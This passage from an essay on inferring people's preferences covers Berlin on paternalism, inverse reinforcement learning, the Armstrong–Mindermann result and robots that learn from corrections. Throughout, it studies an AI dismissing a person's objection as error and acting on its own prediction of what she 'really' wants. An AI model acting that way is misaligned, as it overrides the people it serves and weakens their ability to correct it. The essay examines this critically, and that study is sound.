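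Yudkowsky did not apply the same rule to a very powerful machine. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky thought giving Fred such a genie would be little better than shooting him. But an AI that drafts reports is in a position much more like the friend's, because a report of the wrong length does limited harm and the AI can ask the reviewer.

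### Berlin's objection

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described how someone who sets out to help people can end up like Yudkowsky's politician. The helper starts from a reasonable idea, which Berlin shared, that coercing people is sometimes justifiable for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He then claims to know what they need better than they do. At most, this claim implies that they would not resist him if they were as rational and wise as he is.

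But someone who overrides others may go further and claim that they already want what he is forcing on them, because each of them has a "real" self that wants it, even though everything they feel, do and say suggests otherwise. He can then "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies", and even torture people, while maintaining that he is doing what they want. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. The person using force might even identify the real self with a church, a class or a state, and claim that its members willed whatever it did to them.

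People do welcome some corrections. Ron would thank a doctor who told him about medicine A, and a rule against looking past anyone's stated wishes would leave Fred with an empty box. Berlin could accept this, since he granted that coercing me for my own good may sometimes benefit me and may even increase my liberty. He rejected the further claim that if something is for my own good, I have unknowingly willed it and so am not being coerced.

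Yudkowsky noticed that we say "Fred wants box B" when we mean that Fred would want box B if he knew the diamond was in it. This is harmless when Fred would say the same thing a moment later. But when the reviewer has chosen the long report, "she wants the short one" is false, however good the AI's prediction of what she would want if better informed.

An AI can avoid replacing a user's choice with its own prediction by recording the two separately. For example, it might record that she chose the long report, and that it predicts she would choose the short one if she saw how many readers stop at page two. If she sees the numbers and still chooses the long report, the AI can tell that its prediction was wrong. If it had replaced her choice with its prediction, it would have no record that she disagreed.

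Keeping separate records doesn't tell the AI which one to act on. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. It leaves both questions open. But an AI that keeps the records separate can't avoid these questions by claiming to do only what she wants.

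### Two smokers and a test

De Font-Reaulx ends his paper on inferring people's values with the example of a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking barely affects his health. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help this person smoke, and leaves the answer to future work. The case looks quite different from that of someone who knows the risk and smokes anyway because he enjoys it.

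On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of something to a person is what it is worth to him in itself, plus the difference he expects it to make to other things he cares about. If the only other thing at stake is a serious illness, the value of smoking is

enjoyment − (added chance of illness × badness of illness).

Suppose smoking adds 0.3 to the chance of an illness, and two men each rate the illness at 100 units of badness. The first man gets 10 units of enjoyment from smoking and thinks it adds only 0.01 to the chance. By his estimate, smoking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he smokes. If he knew the true risk, he would value it at 10 − 30 = −20. The second man already knows the risk but gets 40 units of enjoyment, so smoking is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to him, and no further information would change this.

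An AI couldn't tell the two men apart just by watching them smoke, but it could by telling them both the risk. An interpreter can use the same information test on any conflict she wants to attribute to ignorance. She supplies the fact the person seems to be missing and sees whether he still objects. If he changes his mind, his earlier choice was probably an error by his own standards. If he accepts the fact and still objects, ignorance of that fact doesn't explain his objection, and dissent becomes more likely.

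How much more likely depends on how readily people admit mistakes. When 30% of readers missed footnotes, the reviewer's mark against the short report left about a 0.27 probability that she valued completeness. Now the AI shows her the footnote. Suppose she would stand by her mark 95% of the time if she values completeness, and 10% of the time if she had merely missed the figure. If she stands by it, the probability that she values completeness becomes

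(0.27 × 0.95) ÷ (0.27 × 0.95 + 0.73 × 0.1) ≈ 0.78.

If she withdraws it, the probability falls to about 0.02. But if half the people who had missed the figure would defend their marks to save face, the probability would rise only to about 0.41 if she stood by hers. The AI therefore learns more if it makes it easy for her to change her mind, perhaps by mentioning that many readers overlook the footnote.

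A third smoker knows the risk, wants to stop and can't. Telling him the risk again won't change his behaviour, but that doesn't mean he endorses smoking. The interpreter should consider what he thinks of smoking once he is informed, as well as whether he keeps doing it. Harsanyi suggested looking for signs such as a willingness to seek medical help.

### Framing, persuasion and tests that come too late

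What a person wants after learning a fact can depend on how it is stated. In *Goodness*, Geurts imagines a plane crash in which 400 of 600 passengers die and 200 survive. "It's good that 200 people survived" and "It's good that 400 people died" seem to contradict each other, even though 200 surviving and 400 dying are the same outcome in this crash. An AI could tell the first smoker that smoking will make 30 in every 100 people like him seriously ill, or that 70 in every 100 will avoid this. It should tell him both. If his answer still depends on which he hears first, he may have no settled preference for the AI to discover.

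Supplying information can also change what a person wants, not just what she believes. Railton admitted in a note that giving someone the knowledge to judge her interests may disturb her psychology and so alter the thing we are trying to measure. He thought this called for caution but didn't make her interests unknowable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences partly through interaction with AI systems. If we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it has respected those preferences or shaped them.

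An AI that keeps arguing until a reviewer agrees can get her to drop almost any objection. If each new argument, however bad, has a 20% chance of wearing her down, the chance that she has given in after ten arguments is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The AI should decide in advance which fact it thinks she is missing, and accept her answer once she has understood that fact. If it then suspects that she is missing something else, it should be able to say what, because otherwise no answer of hers could disprove the claim that she would agree if she knew more.

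Some differences remain even after people have all the information anyone can give them. The second smoker and Freud knew what they were choosing, and people who agree about every other fact may still disagree about morality. In such cases the test rules out ignorance, but it can't show which side is right. It also depends on the interpreter's own facts being correct. If the figures on how far people read came from a broken page counter, the reviewer would be right to ignore them.

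Sometimes a decision has to be made before anyone can run the test. The patient may be unconscious, or there may be too much to learn. Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, how to write the code for a safe AI. Fred would need years of education, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Railton hoped that we could predict the effect of full information by adding up the effects of many small changes in belief, but he conceded that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he called a "big 'if'".

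An AI in this position has only its prediction, so it should consider how easily the person could reverse the result if the prediction is wrong. If the reviewer is on a flight and hasn't chosen a layout, the AI can use the one it expects her to prefer, because she can change it when she lands. It shouldn't send readers the short report instead of the long one she chose, because she couldn't recall it.

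## Inferring wants from behaviour: rationality as an assumption

An AI usually predicts what a person wants from her past choices. To do this, it has to assume something about how people turn wants into choices.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply the reward function and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to write down the rewards for scrambling an egg. The inverse method infers them from the behaviour of people who can already do it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the largest published application they know of is Google Maps. Its researchers used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic,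 distance, hills and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, they assumed that the person behaves optimally for her own reward function. This is a form of charity that judges her choices by her own goals. An AI that makes this assumption infers what the reviewer would have to want for her choices to be the best ones available, without judging whether it is sensible to like long reports.

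Assuming that people always choose the option they value most leaves no room for mistakes. If a reviewer picks the short report on Monday and the long one on Tuesday, we must conclude that she values them equally, even if she prefers one and picked the other by mistake. If she always picks the short report, we still can't tell whether she values it slightly more than the long one or a hundred times more.

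### What one choice is worth

Most later methods assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options more often but not always. For two options A and B, the formula is

P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

Here R(A) is the reward the person gets from A, and exp is the exponential function. The reliability parameter, β, measures how closely her choices follow her wants. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the better option.

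Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the reviewer prefers short reports, which is odds of 19 to 1. It considers only two possibilities, that the short report is worth one unit more to her than the long one or one unit less. She picks the long report. According to the formula, this choice is exp(β) times as likely if she prefers long reports as if she prefers short ones, so the AI divides its odds by exp(β). The table shows the result for this AI and for one that starts out 99.99% sure.

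| β | How often she picks the report she prefers | Belief that she prefers short, starting from 0.95 | Belief that she prefers short, starting from 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.92 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.72 | 0.9993 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.985 |

If the AI assumes that the reviewer is reliable, her dissent can change its mind. At β = 5, one choice is enough to overturn a belief the AI held with 95% confidence. But if the AI starts out 99.99% sure that she agrees, it will treat her choice as a slip even at β = 5, although on its own model she slips less than once in a hundred choices. People could call either assumption charitable, since the first credits her with good judgement and the second with the right opinion.

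A wrong β does much less harm when the AI has many choices to learn from. If the reviewer picks the short report 73% of the time, an AI that assumes β = 1 infers a reward difference of one unit, and an AI that assumes β = 2 infers half a unit, but both conclude that she prefers short reports. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a person who is more or less random than the AI assumes behaves just like someone with the assumed randomness and rescaled rewards. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does little harm. The choice of β therefore matters most when the AI has a firm opinion and very little evidence, as it does the first time someone disagrees with it.

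### Random errors or unseen reasons

Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. Daniel McFadden applied it to single choices in the 1970s, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, a person always makes the best choice for herself. Her reward from each option has one part that an observer can work out and another that only she knows. If the hidden parts follow a particular statistical distribution, her choices will look random to the observer, and the noisy-rationality formula will give their probabilities. A low β then means that the hidden parts of her reward are large, whereas a machine learning researcher might take it to mean that she makes many mistakes.

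At β = 2, a reviewer who generally prefers short reports by one unit will pick the long one about 12% of the time. If those choices are mistakes, the AI should still send the short report. If she made them when an auditor was visiting, the long report was better for her on those days, and the AI should have sent it. Both explanations predict the same 12%, so more choices of the same kind won't help the AI decide between them. It would have to find out what was different about those days, for instance by checking her calendar or asking her.

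### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

The problem gets worse if the AI doesn't know how good people are at pursuing what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases. The AI observes only the behaviour and has to infer both.

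Suppose the AI knows what the reviewer would do in every situation. She picks the short report whenever its sales figure is on page one, and the long report whenever that figure is in a footnote. Her choices fit the natural explanation, that she wants a short report with the figure in it and overlooks footnotes, but they fit three other pairs of reward function and planner equally well.

| | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI should do for her |
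|---|---|---|---|
| Natural explanation | A short report that contains the figure | Sensibly, except that she overlooks footnotes | Send short reports with the figure on page one |
| Rational | Whatever she picks (1 point for each choice she makes, 0 for any other) | She takes the option with the most points | Send the long report whenever the figure is in a footnote |
| Indifferent | Nothing (0 points for everything) | She follows a fixed habit that has nothing to do with her wants | Anything |
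| Anti-rational | The opposite of what she picks (−1 point for each choice she makes, 0 for any other) | She takes the option with the fewest points | Send whichever report she would turn down |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the reviewer for longer wouldn't help, since the AI already knows everything she would do. Her words don't show what she wants either if the AI treats them as more behaviour. Under the anti-rational explanation, saying "I want short reports" is one more act that defeats her own purposes.

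They also borrow a result about how badly this could turn out. Whatever the AI does, her behaviour is compatible with some reward function under which the AI falls short of the best it could have done by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, and argue that the rule fails here:

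1. Any reward function and planner together produce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The rational, indifferent and anti-rational pairs each take only a line or two of code to build from a description of the behaviour. They are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The natural explanation has to contain much more, because it has to say how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human biases would have to include details like these.
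4. A preference for simplicity will therefore favour one of the absurd pairs.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the reviewer's behaviour doesn't even let the AI tell whether she wants something or its opposite. An alternative explanation could reverse all the wants in the natural one and suppose that she aims for the worst outcome instead of the best. The two reversals cancel out, so the alternative predicts the same behaviour, and it is hardly longer.

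The first two steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language that expresses the natural explanation in a single character, but that would build the answer into the language. The third step is less certain, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their conclusion about it as a conjecture. They point out that Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality vary this much, nobody could infer them from the behaviour alone. A short general theory of human error would undermine this step, but centuries of work on rationality haven't produced one.

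People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wants or planners that no observation of behaviour could establish. One example is the assumption that a reviewer who withdraws her mark on seeing the footnote was wrong before and is right now. The test of supplying a missing fact and seeing whether someone still objects depends on this assumption. An AI that took the reviewer to be anti-rational would conclude that the footnote had misled her.

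The principles of charity and humanity are both candidates for normative assumptions, but charity about the reviewer's reasoning isn't enough by itself. Under the rational pair in the table, she is perfectly rational, yet the AI still sends her long reports because of a footnote she overlooked. To rule out that pair, the AI also has to assume something about the kinds of things people want, as Lewis did when he interpreted Karl and ruled out a basic craving for mud.

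### Why perfect rationality still leaves beliefs open

Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that an interpreter starting from scratch could not interpret a speaker even if she knew the speaker was rational.

Davidson and Lewis both relied on a theorem about a decision theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. According to the theorem, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign her probabilities and values under which she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. An interpreter could infer her beliefs and desires from her preferences if exactly one such assignment fitted them, but usually many do.

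Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example is a woman called Karla, who is considering two possibilities. In one, it snows in London in December and she has a successful career. In the other, it snows in Copenhagen and she has a successful career. Suppose we measure value from a zero point, which is the value of something she is already certain of. Here are two descriptions of her, with numbers made up for illustration:

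| | Snow in London and a career | Snow in Copenhagen and a career |
|---|---|---|
| First description | probability 0.2, value 2 | probability 0.25, value 1 |
| Second description | probability 0.6, value 2/3 | probability 0.5, value 1/2 |

Probability times value is 0.4 for London and 0.25 for Copenhagen in both descriptions. If we adjust the rest of her probabilities and values by the same rule, all her preferences stay the same. But she thinks the Copenhagen possibility is more likely on the first description, and the London one more likely on the second. Presumably there is a fact about which of the two she thinks is more likely, but we can't tell what it is from her preferences.

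The reviewer's mark was ambiguous in the same way, and her reaction to a colleague's assurance about the figure helped to resolve the ambiguity. But this worked only because the interpreter assumed how much she trusted the colleague, which is another belief. In Karla's case, the interpreter knows all her preferences but cannot assume any of her beliefs.

An interpreter can't use Davidson's principle of charity to choose between the two descriptions, because she can apply it only if she already knows which sentences Karla holds true. On the first description, Karla thinks it unlikely that she will have a career and London will have snow, while on the second she thinks it more likely than not.

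Decision theorists have found ways to pick out a single description, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them suits an interpreter starting from scratch. Leonard Savage's theory places stronger conditions on preferences, requiring a person to have preferences about actions that lead to the same result whatever happens, even if a meteorite wipes out humanity or people survive for another 200,000 years. Nobody can perform such an action, and a sensible person may have no preferences about it. James Joyce's theory adds facts about which of two things the person thinks more likely, but an interpreter who knows only physical facts can't find these out. An interpreter must therefore accept many descriptions, impose conditions that real people don't meet, or use information she can't get.

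Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the prospects for a better theory are bleak, but they don't rule one out. Their argument matters less to an AI that knows English, because it can ask Karla which city is more likely to have snow. But the AI then has to assume that she answers honestly and means by her words what other English speakers mean.

### Building in human mistakes

Designers can also give the AI a detailed model of how people go wrong. This is the counterpart of the principle of humanity.

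In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much such models help. They started with the standard equation for a rational planner, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, discounted for delay. They then changed one part at a time to produce different biases. For example, giving too little weight to the future makes the planner short-sighted, and inflating the chances of good outcomes makes it optimistic. They used simulated people because checking an inference about a real person's rewards would require already knowing those rewards.

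In 20 small random environments, an AI observed a simulated person and had to work out which of 64 reward functions she had. When the AI had the right model of the person's bias, it often learned more from her than from a perfectly rational person. This held at some strengths of every bias tested except a distorted sense of gains and losses. Very strong biases often made it harder to learn anything.

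Behaviour shows what a person wants only if she would have behaved differently had she wanted something else. In Chan and colleagues' example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes to go fast. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour shows whether she likes speed. Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational reviewer always picks the short report, whether she prefers it by one unit or by three, but at β = 1 she would pick it 73% of the time if she preferred it by one unit and 95% of the time if she preferred it by three.

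All this depends on having the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues' AI treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, it sometimes ended up with worse beliefs about what she wanted than if it had ignored her behaviour. It did better when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing the exact strength.

Noisy rationality fails here because it treats every choice as an independent chance to make a mistake. Suppose the reviewer picks the long report five times in a row, and the short one has its figure in a footnote each time. An AI that assumes noisy rationality with β = 2 and starts 95% sure that she prefers short reports will end up less than 0.1% sure. Another AI also starts at 95% but believes that 30% of readers never look at footnotes and the rest always do. If she is one of the 30%, she will pick the long report every time, whatever length she prefers.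 This AI's confidence that she prefers short reports falls to 85% after her first choice and is still 85% after the fifth.

The first AI will start sending her nine-page reports she doesn't want if she does overlook footnotes. If she really prefers long reports, the second AI will keep attributing her choices to footnotes for as long as the short reports have them. A model of human mistakes therefore helps an AI avoid mistaking people's errors for their values, but it also gives the AI an explanation that seeing the same choice repeated can't weaken. The AI can find out which explanation is right by moving the figure to page one, because the two then predict different choices.

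### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

A person can behave almost as the AI's model predicts, in every situation and whatever she wants, and still leave the AI badly wrong about her goals. The proof constructs someone who departs from the model only at the actions the AI observes. The error in the inferred reward, measured as squared distance, can then exceed half the largest possible error. This requires a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and a person whose departures from the model exactly match the actions in the AI's data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

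The encouraging result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as an option becomes more rewarding, a person who has stopped preferring an alternative must not start preferring it again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make them choose vanilla. When the condition holds, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the average difference between the model and the person's real behaviour, so a more accurate model guarantees a lower limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also found simple navigation problems in which the condition fails.

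The researchers tested this with ten people playing a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An AI that modelled them as near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved as the researchers made the model closer to how people played, and they saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the estimate. This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number.

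Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. If one reward function gives 0.01 to the short report and nothing to the long one, and another does the reverse, their values are very close but they lead to opposite choices. Two functions that give the short report 1 and 100 respectively, and the long one nothing, are far apart but lead to the same choice. Hong and colleagues also assumed that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

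Skalse and Abate asked instead when an AI with a wrong model would still correctly rank all the possible ways of behaving. If the AI assumes perfect rationality, any error in the model can make the ranking wrong, apart from trivial cases. If it assumes noisy rationality, the ranking is guaranteed to survive a wrong β but no other error. Even a slight mistake about how the person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world can lead to a large error, with no guarantee that it will stay below 0.5 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

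A small mistake about how someone discounts future rewards can cause a large error in the reward function an AI infers. Suppose the AI assumes that the reviewer values next week's rewards at 95% of this week's. It can't tell from her choices whether she gains 950 units whenever she opens a report and loses 1,000 when she closes it a week later, because at that rate the gain and the loss cancel out. The AI might settle on a reward function that includes both. But if she really values next week's rewards at 90%, they no longer cancel, and the AI's reward function overvalues opening a report by 50 units. If the amounts were a hundred times larger, the error would be 5,000 units, and the AI would still have no reason to reject those amounts based on her choices.

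These results concern the worst case, with unlimited data, and Skalse and Abate don't estimate how often such errors would occur in practice. But it is easy to be wrong about how someone thinks the world works, as in Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example.

The AI may also get no warning that its model of how a person decides is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an AI with the wrong model still arrives at a definite reward function, which may not be the person's. Skalse and Abate point out that noisy rationality can fit any behaviour perfectly under some reward function, as long as the person has some chance of taking each action. They recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of information.

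### Letting reliability vary

Some recent work drops the assumption that a person is always equally reliable. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before finding that she likes thrillers most. Her early choices don't express settled preferences, but they aren't quite mistakes either.

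What an AI can learn from her depends on what it assumes about how she learns. If it assumes only that her choices improve until she loses almost nothing by them on average, it can find the best genre for her by copying her latest choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this assumption can't guarantee more, so the AI may never find out how much she prefers thrillers to comedies. If it assumes instead that she is noisily rational about her own improving estimates, and knows her β, it can recover the relative sizes of her rewards from how often she picks each genre, but this stronger assumption can be wrong in more ways.

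Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary from one comparison to the next when training a reward model. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability, D, that the person's answer reflects a cognitive bias. The system then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold at which it starts to distrust an answer and k says how sharply its trust falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts a coin toss whatever the rewards are, so the system learns almost nothing from that answer.

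One example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge looks at the answer as well as the question, so someone who gets the puzzle right keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues trained models on thousands of questions of this kind, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The trained model gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time with a fixed β and 67.6% of the time with a varying β, compared with 42.4% before training. The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points, but where the judge was right less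 than 55% of the time, it rose by one point at most.

The researchers simulated the biased labels and used questions with answers that count as right or least biased. A preference between two reports has no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

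That restriction matters because a judge that mistook a value for a bias would discount the choices that expressed it. Suppose the judge treats a liking for long reports as a bias, and assigns D = 0.8 when the reviewer picks the long report and D = 0.2 when she picks the short one. An AI that was 95% sure she preferred short reports would barely become less confident when she picked a long one. If she picked the long report ten times and the short report once, its confidence would rise to 97%.

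## When an AI treats an objection as a mistake

An AI that lets β vary has to use the same choice to estimate both what the person wants and how reliably she was choosing. The estimates affect each other, because a surprising choice is weaker evidence of an unexpected preference if she was probably being careless.

Statisticians call this effect explaining away. In the earlier example, the reviewer marks the short report as worse if she values completeness (a 10% chance) or misses the footnote (a 30% chance). Before she marks anything, the two are unrelated, so the AI would learn nothing about her values from knowing whether she read the footnote. Her mark makes them related, and raises the probability that she values completeness to 27% and the probability that she missed the footnote to 81%. If the AI then learns from a log that she never scrolled down to the footnote, the first probability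 falls back to 10%, because the oversight fully explains her mark and the mark is no longer evidence about her values. If the AI learns instead that she did read the footnote, the probability that she values completeness rises to 100%.

The AI reasons well here because the log is separate evidence of an oversight. Its reasoning is weaker when it has only the choice itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that she chooses carefully (β = 5) and a 10% chance that she picks at random (β = 0). It is 95% sure that she prefers short reports by one unit, and gives the remaining 5% to her preferring long ones by one unit. She picks the long one. The AI now thinks there is a 47% chance that she prefers long reports and a 50% chance that she picked at random. If it had started out 99.9% sure, those chances would be under 2% and 88%. In both cases the only sign of carelessness is that she disagreed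 with the AI, and the more confident the AI was in its own view, the more likely it thinks it is that she was careless.

### A robot that doubts the people correcting it

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this kind of inference into a robot arm that carries a cup. People teach the arm by guiding it through the whole task or by pushing it while it works. The robot scores each path by a few measurable features, such as how close the cup stays to the table, and tries to learn how much weight the person gives to each. It also estimates β from each demonstration or push. If some set of weights makes the person's action look sensible, β comes out high and the robot moves towards those weights. If no set does, β comes out low and the robot mostly keeps its existing weights.

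For a push, the robot compares the force the person used with the smallest force that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. Its estimate is

β = *k* / (2λ(*F*² − *F*\*²))

where *F* is the strength of the push, *F*\* is the smallest force that would have done, *k* is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ says how much the robot assumes people dislike effort. Suppose *k*/2λ is 1 and the robot tracks only the cup's height. A push of 5 units that is mostly sideways, with 3 units of downward force, gives 1/(25 − 9), or about 0.06. A push of 3.1 units with the same downward force gives 1/(9.61 − 9), or about 1.6. The robot assumes that people don't waste effort, so if a push looks wasteful, it was probably about something other than height.

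Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for what they were correcting in only half the tasks. Each person corrected one version that estimated β and another that kept it fixed. The version that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the behaviour the researchers had asked people to teach when the robot lacked the feature, and the two versions did about equally well when it had the feature. Participants also reported that the version that estimated β learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it.

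The method helps because a push usually changes several things at once. Someone who turns the cup upright will probably also raise or lower it slightly. A robot with a fixed β and no feature for the cup's angle treats this as a correction to the cup's height. In one of the researchers' examples, the robot's path began to swing up and down as it learned from successive pushes.

But the pushes the robot ignores may be the ones it most needs to learn from. A push it can't explain may mean that it has left out something the person cares about, while other pushes only adjust the weights on features it already has. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what she meant, but that a robot assisting her might dismiss the correction and carry on. They also acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model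 of how people choose. Suppose the reviewer marks reports down for a patronising tone, and the AI tracks only length and figures. Her marks will look random to the AI, and each one will make it more confident that she is careless.

The robot can also be confident and wrong. In another test, twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, β was low, as it should have been. From another, some of their paths also stayed well clear of a laptop. The robot did have a feature for the laptop, and it wrongly inferred from these paths, with high confidence, that people cared about the laptop.

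An AI can also mistake good teaching for error. The robot's measure implied that the best way to keep the cup near the table was to lower it at once and slide it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural to them, so the robot treated their demonstrations as poor attempts. It could identify what they wanted only by combining all twelve demonstrations.

### Asking what is missing

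In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks the person to teach it the missing feature when β falls below a threshold. Several times, from different starting points, she moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. A small neural network learns a feature that decreases along each of these paths. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then learns from the push it couldn't explain before, which now helps it estimate how much she cares about the laptop.

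Twelve people used the method in a simulation to teach three features, with ten paths for each feature. The features they taught were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not significantly worse than those taught by experts. But the researchers had told the participants which features to teach, and all twelve had a technical background. Someone who pushes the arm away because it makes her uncomfortable may not know how to demonstrate comfort.

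Other corrections have too many possible explanations. A person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the teacher moves the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the object she moved can explain the change. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop. When the teacher moved the arm, none of the four models could learn that only the laptop mattered, but one could when she moved the laptop. The researchers did all the teaching themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the method. An AI could do something similar by letting the reviewer edit the short report. If she moves the sales figure to page one and adds nothing, she probably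 wasn't objecting to the length.

People can also say what they care about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to determine which features matter, and demonstrations to determine how much each one matters.

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but can't tell whether the person was paying attention to it. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been concentrating on the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) represents this difference by giving each feature its own β. The probability of a demonstration depends on each feature's β multiplied by its weight. If the β for distance from the laptop is zero, the product is zero whatever the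 weight is, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't reveal the weight.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks her to demonstrate the task again with those in mind. In simulation and with real users, this method recovered people's rewards better than asking at random did. The robot doesn't have to decide for itself whether she was indifferent or distracted. But a language model first narrows the list to features that seem relevant to the task, so the robot may never ask about an unusual concern.

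### Sensible choices based on a different picture

A person can also choose carefully and still look irrational because she pictures the task differently from the AI. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. She doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An AI that knows the building is unlocked, and assumes that she knows too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

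The researchers turned this into a set of mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had gaps that a person could walk through if she noticed them. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the gaps. She reached the pink goal in one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. An AI that inferred only her rewards inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. Another AI, which also inferred whether she knew about the gaps, correctly concluded that she preferred pink. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of the easier cases right.

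The second AI had a good reason to attribute ignorance to her. Not knowing about the gaps, together with a preference for pink, explained all three of her trips, while a preference for yellow couldn't explain her trip to the pink goal. By contrast, the AI that blamed random picking had no evidence except its own surprise.

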